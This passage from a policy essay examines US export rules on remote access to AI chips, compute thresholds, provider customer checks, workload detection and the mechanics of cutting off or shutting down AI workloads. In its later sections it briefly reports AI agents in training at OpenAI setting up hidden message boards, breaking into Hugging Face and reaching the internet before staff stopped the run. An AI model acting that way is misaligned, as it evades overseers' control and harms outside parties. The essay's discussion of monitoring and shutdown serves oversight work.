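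The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers. If it bought its chips to serve a Brazilian bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license at that point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even if the current owner took no part in the original export. A company also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger foreign machine, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

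An exception lets Chinese shopping and social-media companies keep large rented clusters for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exception works only if somebody checks what the customer is running.

Under the rule, the license still attaches to the chip, and remote access is the use that makes the license necessary. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the SemiAnalysis article, overstates the rule when it says that remote access is treated as an export. Wiley's lawyers likewise think BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without overturning it. The rule's narrower scope gives it a more conventional legal basis than the June letter to Anthropic had.

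The narrower approach leaves a large gap. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Texas never leaves the country, so there seems to be no export, re-export or foreign transfer for BIS to license. A Chinese company that loses its machines in Malaysia could apparently rent the same kind in the United States, unless another rule or the cloud company stops it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over those rentals.

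### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's data sheet advertises twice that speed, but only for calculations that let the chip skip many of the zeros, and the export measure does not count that speedup. Perkins Coie compares 790 million TPP to 50,000 high-end chips, which also gives 15,800 per chip.

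| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed, in trillions of operations a second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | about 40,000 | 300, or just over four racks |
| GB300 | 2,500 | about 60,000 | 200, or just under three racks |

The GB300 reaches the threshold with fewer chips because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, and the export measure uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 on 16-bit numbers, so a developer that trains in 16 bits would get a third less useful compute below the threshold from GB300s than from GB200s.

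For the other chips in the table, dividing 12 million by 16 gives a total 16-bit speed of 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a reasonable assumption is that they average 40 percent of their top speed, or 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second.

At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take a little over a year. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more computation than this pose systemic risks. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. To finish that run in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, some 43 times the threshold.

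Training a leading model from scratch below the threshold would take too long to be useful. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training it on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, or roughly two years at the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, at 40,000 TPP each, total about 92 million TPP, between seven and eight times the threshold.

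But a developer can still do a lot with 760 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips with about the same arithmetic speed as the H100. At the threshold, the same training run would take about five months. University laboratories and companies that adapt existing models mostly need far less computing power. As training methods become more efficient, developers will be able to train stronger models within the same limit, so BIS would have to keep lowering it to restrict the same level of ability.

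The rule also covers companies that run models but don't train them. Chips answering users might plausibly reach only a tenth of their top speed, because they spend so much time fetching weights from memory. At that speed, 12 million TPP would produce about 360,000 Kimi K3 tokens a second, enough to serve 7,200 people at once at 50 tokens a second each. A popular chatbot would therefore need a license to run from a single foreign data center, but a small business service would not.

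By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The new rule treats less than half that amount as significant. The two limits cover different customers, because BIS worries more about a Chinese developer than about, say, a Polish or Indian one.

### How the threshold adds up

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts compute at one data center or across "linked data centers", meaning sites that operate as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. If BIS counted each site separately, a cloud company could spread one large cluster over ten buildings and stay under the limit in each.

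A customer might still rent 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites, for a total of 7,500. Split up this way, the chips would be of limited use for a main training run, in which they must constantly exchange results. They would work well for answering users and for much of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model makes many separate attempts at a task. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers. BIS's precaution may therefore encourage cloud companies to divide up their networks.

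The rule is less clear about how to count several customers at the same site. In explaining it, BIS refers in one place to compute for "an entity" from the listed countries and in another to compute for "companies". A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese universities is over the limit if BIS adds customers together, but well under it if BIS counts each one separately. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider commenting on both the threshold and the aggregation method.

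### A condition on the supply of chips

The BIS rule makes a data center's supply of chips depend on whom it serves, so the data center has to choose between its Chinese customers and its next shipment. BIS does not order any data center to close an account. According to an August news report, Nvidia applied the same kind of pressure on its own behalf. The US government is now applying it to foreign companies that it could not easily command directly.

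A data center that already served Chinese customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue serving them. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a growing cloud company, which needs each new generation of chips to stay competitive. It may matter much less to an owner that already has all the chips it wants and rents them to one Chinese tenant.

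Losing the machines affects the tenant the same way a freeze does, because its service stops or its training run ends early. But the tenant can't easily challenge the decision. Its contract is with the data center, which will blame the rule, and BIS can say it never told anyone to suspend the account. BIS could also refuse the license after a case-by-case review in which the tenant may have little say because it is not the applicant.

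The notice is also very long. Many of Tether's targets needed little more than an hour to move their money once they saw a freeze coming. Again assuming 40 percent of top speed, a developer with 2,300 GB200s could carry out about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough to train a substantial model, and then take the weights home before the deadline. The long notice does protect the tenant's users and give data centers time to apply, so it makes sense if BIS mainly wants to limit China's supply of compute over several years, but it would make little sense in an emergency.

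Applying for a license could also be risky. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that served such customers in the past. An applicant has to tell BIS about its existing business, and if BIS believes that business was already unlawful, the company may prefer to drop the customer quietly.

### Is it better to let Chinese companies rent?

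BIS argues that rented compute, like purchased compute, can train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. The argument for consistency is hard to dispute, because if it is dangerous for a Chinese developer to buy 2,300 Blackwell chips for its Indonesian office, it is not much safer for the developer to rent them there.

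One argument for allowing rentals is that the United States can stop them later. Access to chips in an American company's data center can be cut off within a day, but chips in China keep working whatever the US government decides. Rentals from American clouds also let US agencies keep collecting the information that Tan mentions. Both benefits are smaller when the provider is a Malaysian company, which answers to Malaysian law and has less reason to help American intelligence.

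They are also smaller for training than for inference. Once a developer has trained its model and copied the weights, ending the rental does not take the model away. A company that rents chips to answer its users has to keep renting them, so it can still be cut off later. This suggests stricter limits on renting for training than for inference. The November rule exempts recommender systems but otherwise treats the two alike, probably because a chip exporter cannot tell which one a tenant will do.

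American policy on sales makes the rule harder to defend. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider individual applications to sell China chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory speed, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* by Introl, a data-center services company. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. The Federal Register text limits shipments to China and Macau to half the number that American customers get, and requires the buyer to run KYC checks to prevent unauthorized remote use. A Chinese company can therefore apply to own H200s in China, where no American can switch them off, or to rent them in Malaysia, where someone outside China still could. If the United States wants to keep its power to cut off compute, it should be more willing to approve rentals than sales.

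Much of the rule's burden falls on others. Data centers in Malaysia and Brazil now need American permission to buy chips for any customer, even a local hospital, while their US-owned competitors do not. BIS also warns that it may impose import restrictions or further controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Governments that already resented depending on American suppliers now have another reason to look for alternatives, so the rule could slowly weaken the reliance on those suppliers that makes it work.

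BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS's staff know the chip trade best, so their absence from the drafting might explain the uncertainty over how to count several customers. Still, unlike Lutnick's private letter to Anthropic, the rule is a published text that anyone can read, comment on and challenge.

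### The first weeks

The chip industry had begun to drop Chinese customers before the rule came out. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 7 November, in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. A cloud company could have met that condition while still earning up to 49 percent of its revenue in China.

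Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that sellers have become much stricter since the rule and now refuse to supply specialist AI clouds if any capacity goes to Chinese companies. The rule allows up to 12 million TPP, and more for recommender systems, but a seller can't easily check how many chips each tenant uses in a foreign data center or what they use them for. A promise to have no Chinese tenants is much easier to check. If the CNBC report is right, the threshold may do little in practice to protect small Chinese customers.

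According to SemiAnalysis, as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI, companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. The $12.58 billion combines delays with cancellations, which are much more serious, and some of the business may return once BIS starts granting licenses.

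Malaysia's government seems to have reacted too. On 24 November, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that it had advised the country's data centers not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed. The blacklist is separate from the new rule, and Malaysia may have had its own reasons for the advice. But Malaysia is one of the five countries that now need licenses, and it has a lot to lose if BIS decides that it tolerates evasion.

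Chinese developers still have other sources of compute, including smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips. If the estimate is even roughly right, smuggling has supplied far more compute than any rental in the public record. The new rule doesn't affect chips already in China.

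SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training into China and keep running models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Publishing Kimi K3's weights would help keep it available abroad, because foreign companies could then run it for their own customers on their own machines. Those companies would presumably not be supplying compute to Moonshot, but Moonshot would give up much of the revenue from serving users outside China.

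The best public evidence of what a Chinese developer could lose is in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot has not confirmed this, and nobody can test the forecast until the February deadline passes. A complete loss looks unlikely from the rule's text, which leaves Moonshot some compute at each site and the chance of a license for more, but the sellers' refusal to supply clouds that have any Chinese tenants makes such a loss considerably more likely.

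## Identifying the customer and the workload

A provider that wants to stop one customer and spare the rest needs to know who that customer is and, if the customer also has harmless work on the same account, which job to stop. Chip sellers that refuse to supply any cloud with Chinese tenants don't have to find out what each tenant is doing.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compute providers take on four roles in enforcing AI rules. As securers, they would protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would log how much compute each customer used. As verifiers, they would check who customers are and what kind of work they run. As enforcers, they would limit or stop customers that broke the rules. The proposal covers only the few customers that use enough compute to build or run the most capable models. The table shows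 what Heim and colleagues considered feasible in 2024 and what governments and providers have done since.

| Role | Feasibility in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Good enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against well-funded experts | Mostly commercial practice, with uneven results |
| Record keeper | High, because providers already keep records for billing | Ordinary business records; a federal duty to report large foreign training runs lasted only on paper |
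| Verifier | Likely for identity, and for spotting large training or inference jobs | Ownership checks tied to chip exports; a broader draft rule was unfinished when President Biden left office |
| Enforcer | High for a whole account; not possible for one model unless the provider sees the customer's code or data | Sanctions, export rules and the providers' own terms |

The US government came closest to the full scheme in October 2023, when President Biden ordered cloud companies to report foreigners who used their machines to train very large models. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). Providers' role as enforcers has therefore developed further than their role as verifiers. They can close any account today, but for most customers no US rule specifies how to identify the accounts that should be closed.

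### Checking the customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the checks that banks make on their clients for use by compute providers. Suppose a new company wants to rent 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

The provider first decides whether the order is large enough to need a check. Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations, which providers can easily calculate from the chip-hours they bill. They suggested starting at the amount of compute used for leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and reviewing the threshold regularly. If the threshold were 10^25 operations and the company's 10,000 chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, the company would reach it after about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days. The provider would get warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, on about day 15 and day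 23. If the company had not passed the check by day 29, it would lose access. In practice the provider would know the size of the order much sooner, because hardly anyone rents that many chips without negotiating with the provider's sales staff.

The November export rule instead limits the speed of a customer's chips to 12 million TPP, which this company would exceed on the first day. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking both speed and total computation. A developer that splits a model's training between two providers might stay below the threshold for total computation at each, but the providers could still tell from its speed that it was running a large workload.

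Next, the provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers, and checks them against government registries. Because the company may be a front, the provider also asks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of 2024 defined a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. Four shareholders with 24 percent each would fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to work out who had substantial control.

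Under export rules, a customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. A Shanghai investor with 30 percent of a Singapore start-up would appear in the provider's know-your-customer (KYC) file, but the stake alone would not make the start-up Chinese under the export rules.

The company may plan to sublet the chips, so the provider also asks what the compute is for and who the sub-tenants are. The 2024 draft rule would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to run their own identification programs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Without such a duty, the provider may know only the reseller's name, and freezing the reseller's account would cut off all its customers. A KYC check also does not identify the people who use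 a customer's service, and in June even Anthropic could not sort such users by nationality.

Finally, the provider records its decision to supply or refuse the compute, and reports the company to the government if it fits a high-risk profile. The warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, unclear funding, and large flows of data to or from a country of concern. Another is a request for much more compute than today's leading models needed, though an honest developer trying to build the next leading model would also make such a request.

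Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial companies spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Compute providers should need to spend far less on customer checks, because so few customers rent enough chips to reach the threshold. But that number will grow if the threshold stays fixed while more developers train large models.

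The banking precedent is less encouraging about accuracy. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, banks reported much more, but their customers became more evasive. The reporting threshold of $10,000 in a day was well known, so some people split their money into smaller amounts, which became known as structuring, and others hid behind shell companies.

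Compute providers would face similar incentives. If the government fines a provider for failing to report a target but not for reporting an innocent customer, the provider will probably report too many customers. To catch a developer that splits its work among several providers, the providers would also have to compare their customer lists, which US antitrust law may restrict because they are competitors. They could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names two lists have in common without revealing the others.

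### What a provider can see without reading the data

A provider knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the network connects them. Many providers also record power use, chip activity and traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and concluded that providers often already use such measurements to improve their services.

A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, often for weeks. The chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little of it goes to the internet. A service answering users has continual outside traffic, which tends to rise and fall with the time of day. Training also takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because after each prediction the chips must also calculate how to adjust the weights.

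*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how much a provider could learn from nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The study took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, using one to eight chips at a time. Its classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, catching 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the rest. The classifier needed no access to the customer's code, data or weights, and taking the readings did not slow the job.

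Whoever controls a machine's software could fake those readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power with an external probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, they clamped the probe around the cables feeding an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. But all the traces came from a single chip, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on others.

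Both classifiers did worse on some jobs that the researchers had disguised. A commercial data center also runs a much wider mix of software than any laboratory test, on clusters thousands of times larger. The larger scale may help the provider, since Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was harder to hide than training on one.

Providers may be able to observe less about their largest customers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), describes how leading AI laboratories rent bare machines from specialist clouds and generally limit the clouds' staff to read-only access. A customer that controls all the software on a machine can also influence what the machine reports. For these customers, a provider would have to rely more on billing records, network traffic and power measurements taken outside the machine.

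Telling one model from another is harder than telling training from inference. Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers distinguished ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. But an architecture is only the layout of the calculation. If somebody retrained a copy of Kimi K3 to write malware, the copy would do the same arithmetic as the original with different numbers, and a power meter would show almost no difference. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ran on the same model, so a provider ordered to stop only Mythos 5 would need Anthropic's help.

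The line between training and inference may also stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers get more capability from models after the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model's attempts at a task are inference and the updates to its weights in between are training.

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a customer was training a model, which is usually legal. In May 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI began using a server on the company's network as a message board. Nanos and colleagues report that OpenAI found and cleared it on 4 July, more than seven weeks later. Within days, agents had set up another board and started breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face discovered the break-in because it was the victim. Neither a KYC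 check nor a classifier would have raised an alarm, because the customer was OpenAI and the workload would have looked like ordinary AI work.

### Encrypted jobs

Customers can use confidential computing to hide their work even from a provider that tries to inspect it. The chip processes data inside a sealed area that the provider's staff can't read. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer this service.

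A provider can end an encrypted job without knowing what the machine is calculating, because it still controls access to the machine, its electricity and its network connection. It can also count chip-hours and measure power. But it cannot inspect a suspicious job before deciding whether to stop it, so it is more likely to suspend the whole account or do nothing.

The same hardware could eventually let a chip certify that a customer had run a particular safety test, or had not used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use.

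### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a provider has 10,000 large customers, ten of which are real targets. Its detector catches 99 percent of targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about ten targets and 100 innocent customers, so only about one flag in eleven will be correct. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many real targets a provider has. But when targets are this rare, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

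The next table keeps the same customers and changes the detector. The second row uses the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, assuming that the provider runs their classifier once on each customer and that only the ten targets are training models.

| Detector | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
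| 98.9% detection, 3.06% false alarms | 10 | 306 | 1 in 32 |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |
| First detector, then a second one just as good that makes unrelated mistakes | 10 | 1 | 10 in 11 |
| First detector, then a second one that repeats half of its false alarms | 10 | 50 | 1 in 6 |

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two classifiers that both rely on power use will tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging an unusual but harmless job. Asking the customer what it is doing, or checking who owns it, is more likely to add new information. Repeating the same test can lead the provider to wrongly flag more customers. If the provider ran the first detector every day, and each day's mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag 97 percent of its innocent customers at least once a year.

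If the provider froze every flagged account automatically, it would shut down about 100 innocent businesses to stop ten targets. About nine in ten freezes would be wrong. By comparison, Tether has released only about 12 percent of the addresses it has blocked. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when providers report customers to a regulator, and a freeze harms a customer much more than a report does.

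It makes more sense to use the flags to start inquiries. A large cloud company can look into 110 cases, and a customer could clear up many of them by explaining the job. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare in advance what they plan to run, so that the provider can compare the declaration with its measurements and investigate any mismatch. During the investigation, the provider could limit the suspicious job without stopping it.

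Automatic freezing is easier to defend when it doesn't depend on a detector searching for rare cases. For instance, if a court has named an account, software can safely match the name and freeze the account. Automatic freezing may also be justified against a program that is spreading from server to server, provided that staff review the freeze at once and can reverse it quickly.

### The privacy objection

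Lu argues in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that some kinds of compute monitoring would violate the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents. A cloud company that inspects an account to enforce its own terms is acting privately and can usually give the government what it finds. But if a law forces the company to search customers' data for signs of dangerous training, a court may treat it as the government's agent, and the search may need a warrant. A customer that encrypts its data, like someone who locks a briefcase, has taken a step to keep it private.

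Usage records have weaker legal protection. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers had no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dialed, because the telephone company recorded those numbers for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat a customer's usage logs and the amount of compute it buys the same way, but to protect encrypted content.

Searches based on automatic flags could also be challenged in court. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that officials acted unlawfully when they opened files that a company's software had flagged but none of its staff had viewed. Two others have ruled the opposite way. Officials who go straight from a classifier's alarm to a customer's data will face the same argument, so having the provider's staff review each alarm first could help in court as well as reduce mistakes.

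The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a provider say. Lu thinks the government could probably require a company to report facts it already collects. Requiring the company to judge whether a model might help hackers is more doubtful, because that judgment is partly opinion. Forcing the company to write software to get around its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

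Supporters of monitoring reply that they don't need the protected data. The scheme Egan and Heim propose relies on chip-hours and ordinary company information. Heim and colleagues add that it would cover a small number of large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disputes part of the constitutional argument. Kerr argues that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Critics answer that anyone can learn a language, but only someone with the key can read an encrypted file.

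These replies work well for a scheme that counts chip-hours, but a selective cut-off usually needs more information. Chip-hours show how large a job is but very little about whether it is dangerous. Lu accepts that regulators face a trade-off, because the information that is easiest to collect lawfully may not be the best indicator of risk.

Physical measurements may also reveal the content of a customer's work. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. A court might therefore hesitate to treat 10 million power readings a second like a list of dialed numbers. The provider could reduce the risk by recording fewer readings, since Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with one reading in 256.

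### Weak separation between customers

Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, many of them specialist AI clouds. On some they could see information about other customers. At one provider, the key behind a monitoring dashboard gave access to the records of every customer, including banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. At another, they used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run code on another's machines. The providers fixed the faults after SemiAnalysis reported them. It is hard to know how common such faults are, because the article describes individual cases without giving an overall rate, and the providers had supplied the clusters for testing.

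Poor separation between customers can lead a provider to freeze the wrong one. If an intruder runs a dangerous job on another customer's machines, the billing records point to the victim. Freezing that account would stop the victim's business, while the intruder could move to another account. Before freezing an account for what its machines are doing, a provider needs evidence that the account's owner started the job.

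Monitoring records can also leak. The exposed dashboard data included live chip use, project names and statistics on AI services, the kind of information a provider would collect to classify workloads. A competitor could use this data to learn when a developer was training a new model. If the provider stored its suspicions in the same system, a customer under investigation could find out and move its work before the freeze. The dashboard data also identified some resellers' customers, who might not appear in a KYC file.

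Governments that want small cloud providers to enforce cutoffs should therefore first make sure those providers are good at security. They could require a provider to pass an outside security test before they rely on its records to identify a target. Until a provider passes, it would be safer to limit it to checking customers' identities and acting on orders that name a specific account.

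## Carrying out the cut-off, and what it does not reach

Even after identifying its target, a provider can rarely cut it off with a single command. A large customer may have hundreds of digital keys, jobs waiting in a queue, machines in several buildings and years of stored data. The provider also has to be able to undo the freeze if the order turns out to be wrong.

### From the order to the restart

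The provider first confirms that the order is genuine and works out which accounts it covers. A forged court order would be an easy way to shut down a competitor, so the provider should call the court or agency back on a known number. An order usually names a company or a model, while the provider's systems list only account and job numbers, and a large company may have dozens of accounts. A wrong match would cut off an innocent business, as Google's mistaken suspension of Railway did.

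A second person's approval of the match takes a few minutes and, unlike Tether's extra signatures, gives the target no warning. If a job is attacking other people's computers, the provider would do better to stop that one job immediately and confirm the match afterwards, since the customer can restart a harmless job the same day.

The provider then revokes the customer's credentials, the passwords and keys that let people and programs control its machines. It does this before halting anything, because large customers run software that automatically replaces any machine that stops. Revoking every credential is quick and unlikely to miss anything, but it locks out the customer's engineers, who know best how to shut a job down safely. A gentler option is to let a few named people read logs and settings but not start jobs or download model weights.

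Next, the provider stops allocating new machines. This is the mildest measure, because everything already running carries on, and a provider with doubts about its evidence could go no further while it asks questions. A growing service would soon run short of chips, but a training run that already has all its chips would be unaffected. The provider must also decide whether to hold any idle machines for the customer or rent them to others, since renting them out would make the freeze harder to reverse.

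Halting the running machines causes most of the harm, and how much depends on the job. Developers save copies of a training run at regular intervals because chips often fail. If they save a run on 50,000 chips every half hour, a sudden stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, or about 12,500 chip-hours. Each day the chips then sit idle wastes 1.2 million chip-hours. For training, then, the length of the freeze matters far more than how abruptly it starts, and the provider gains little by waiting for a convenient moment.

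A sudden stop is much worse for inference, because it interrupts every user mid-task. The provider could instead slow the service over several hours, so that a hospital, for example, has time to switch to another model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Congress has not passed, lists gradual measures such as slowing a model's output, reducing its share of compute, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures are of little use against a model that is doing serious damage every minute.

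The shortest published time for a stop is for OpenAI's own research machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system, called Control Room, can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system covers jobs that use models in research, including training and testing, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). A monitoring program sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The software briefly stores the results of these checks, so a stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software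 refuses every request until the system is working again.

A cloud company couldn't easily copy this. OpenAI runs the software that produces its models' output, so it can refuse a request before the model answers. A provider that rents out bare machines doesn't see those requests, so it has to turn off the machines or their network connection. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

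OpenAI had been much slower two months earlier. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the public internet. Monitoring software raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through to an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and employees ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users less than five hours after Lutnick's letter, although it had already had some warning by telephone.

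The provider can isolate the machines from the network before or after it halts them. A running machine's memory holds information that investigators may need and that disappears when the machine loses power. If the machines are attacking someone, cutting their outside connections ends the attack and leaves time to copy that information. But if the provider suspects that its isolation is faulty, it should halt the machines first, even though the information in memory will be lost.

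A cut-off should almost always freeze the customer's storage rather than delete it. The main argument for deletion is that it prevents someone from stealing a dangerous model's weights from the provider, but it removes only the provider's copy and destroys evidence the customer would need for an appeal. Tether can destroy tokens and later issue new ones to their rightful owner, but nobody can restore a model whose only copy has been deleted. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. An order to a cloud company should also suspend its usual deletion deadlines, such as Microsoft's 60 days, so that the data isn't deleted during a long freeze.

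Advance notice lets an innocent customer correct a mistake and warn its users, but it gives a guilty one time to move elsewhere. For most freezes, the provider could reasonably notify the customer when the freeze takes effect and say which order or contract term it relies on. The Act would also have companies tell users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. The cloud company has no contract with many of these users and may not know who they are, so the developer usually has to notify them.

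To verify the stop, the provider needs evidence from a source other than the tool that sent the command. It can check that the machines' power use and network traffic have fallen and that nothing new has started under the customer's other accounts. OpenAI's September run shows the danger of assuming that an automatic stop has worked. Under the Act, a company would have to confirm to the Department of Homeland Security that it had carried out an order, and officials would then check through audits, telemetry or a visit.

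Restoring service is safest in stages, starting with storage and credentials and ending with the full number of machines. In an incident OpenAI reported, for example, a safety mechanism had paused some of the software that assigns compute to models, but other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes took effect together, removing several groups of machines from service and disrupting models for about 30 minutes. A provider should therefore clear old instructions before it lifts a freeze.

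### Legal duties to be able to stop

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of very large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required operators of computing clusters, such as cloud companies, to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. This applied to customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, initially defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would also have had to be able to stop training a covered model and shut down every copy under their control.

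SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with fast connections between them that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, or half as many working on 8-bit numbers, so most specialist clouds would have been too small to qualify. The duty covered the customer's machines in general, so the operator would not have had to pick out one model. The bill did not specify when an operator should use the power.

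The AI Kill Switch Act would apply mainly to companies that sell access to finished models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after the news that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. A covered company would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Act would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of compute to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering them to others. Failing to obey an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

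A cloud company that hosts another developer's model might well meet that definition, but one that only rents out machines probably would not, because it doesn't operate the AI system. The Act's list of required abilities also includes inference but not training, and a developer could argue that an unfinished model is not yet a covered system. SB 1047 covered both training and the companies that rent out compute, so it would have filled two of the largest gaps in the newer bill. But its shutdown provisions did not let any official order a stop, whereas the Kill Switch Act allows this once the government determines that a serious incident has occurred.

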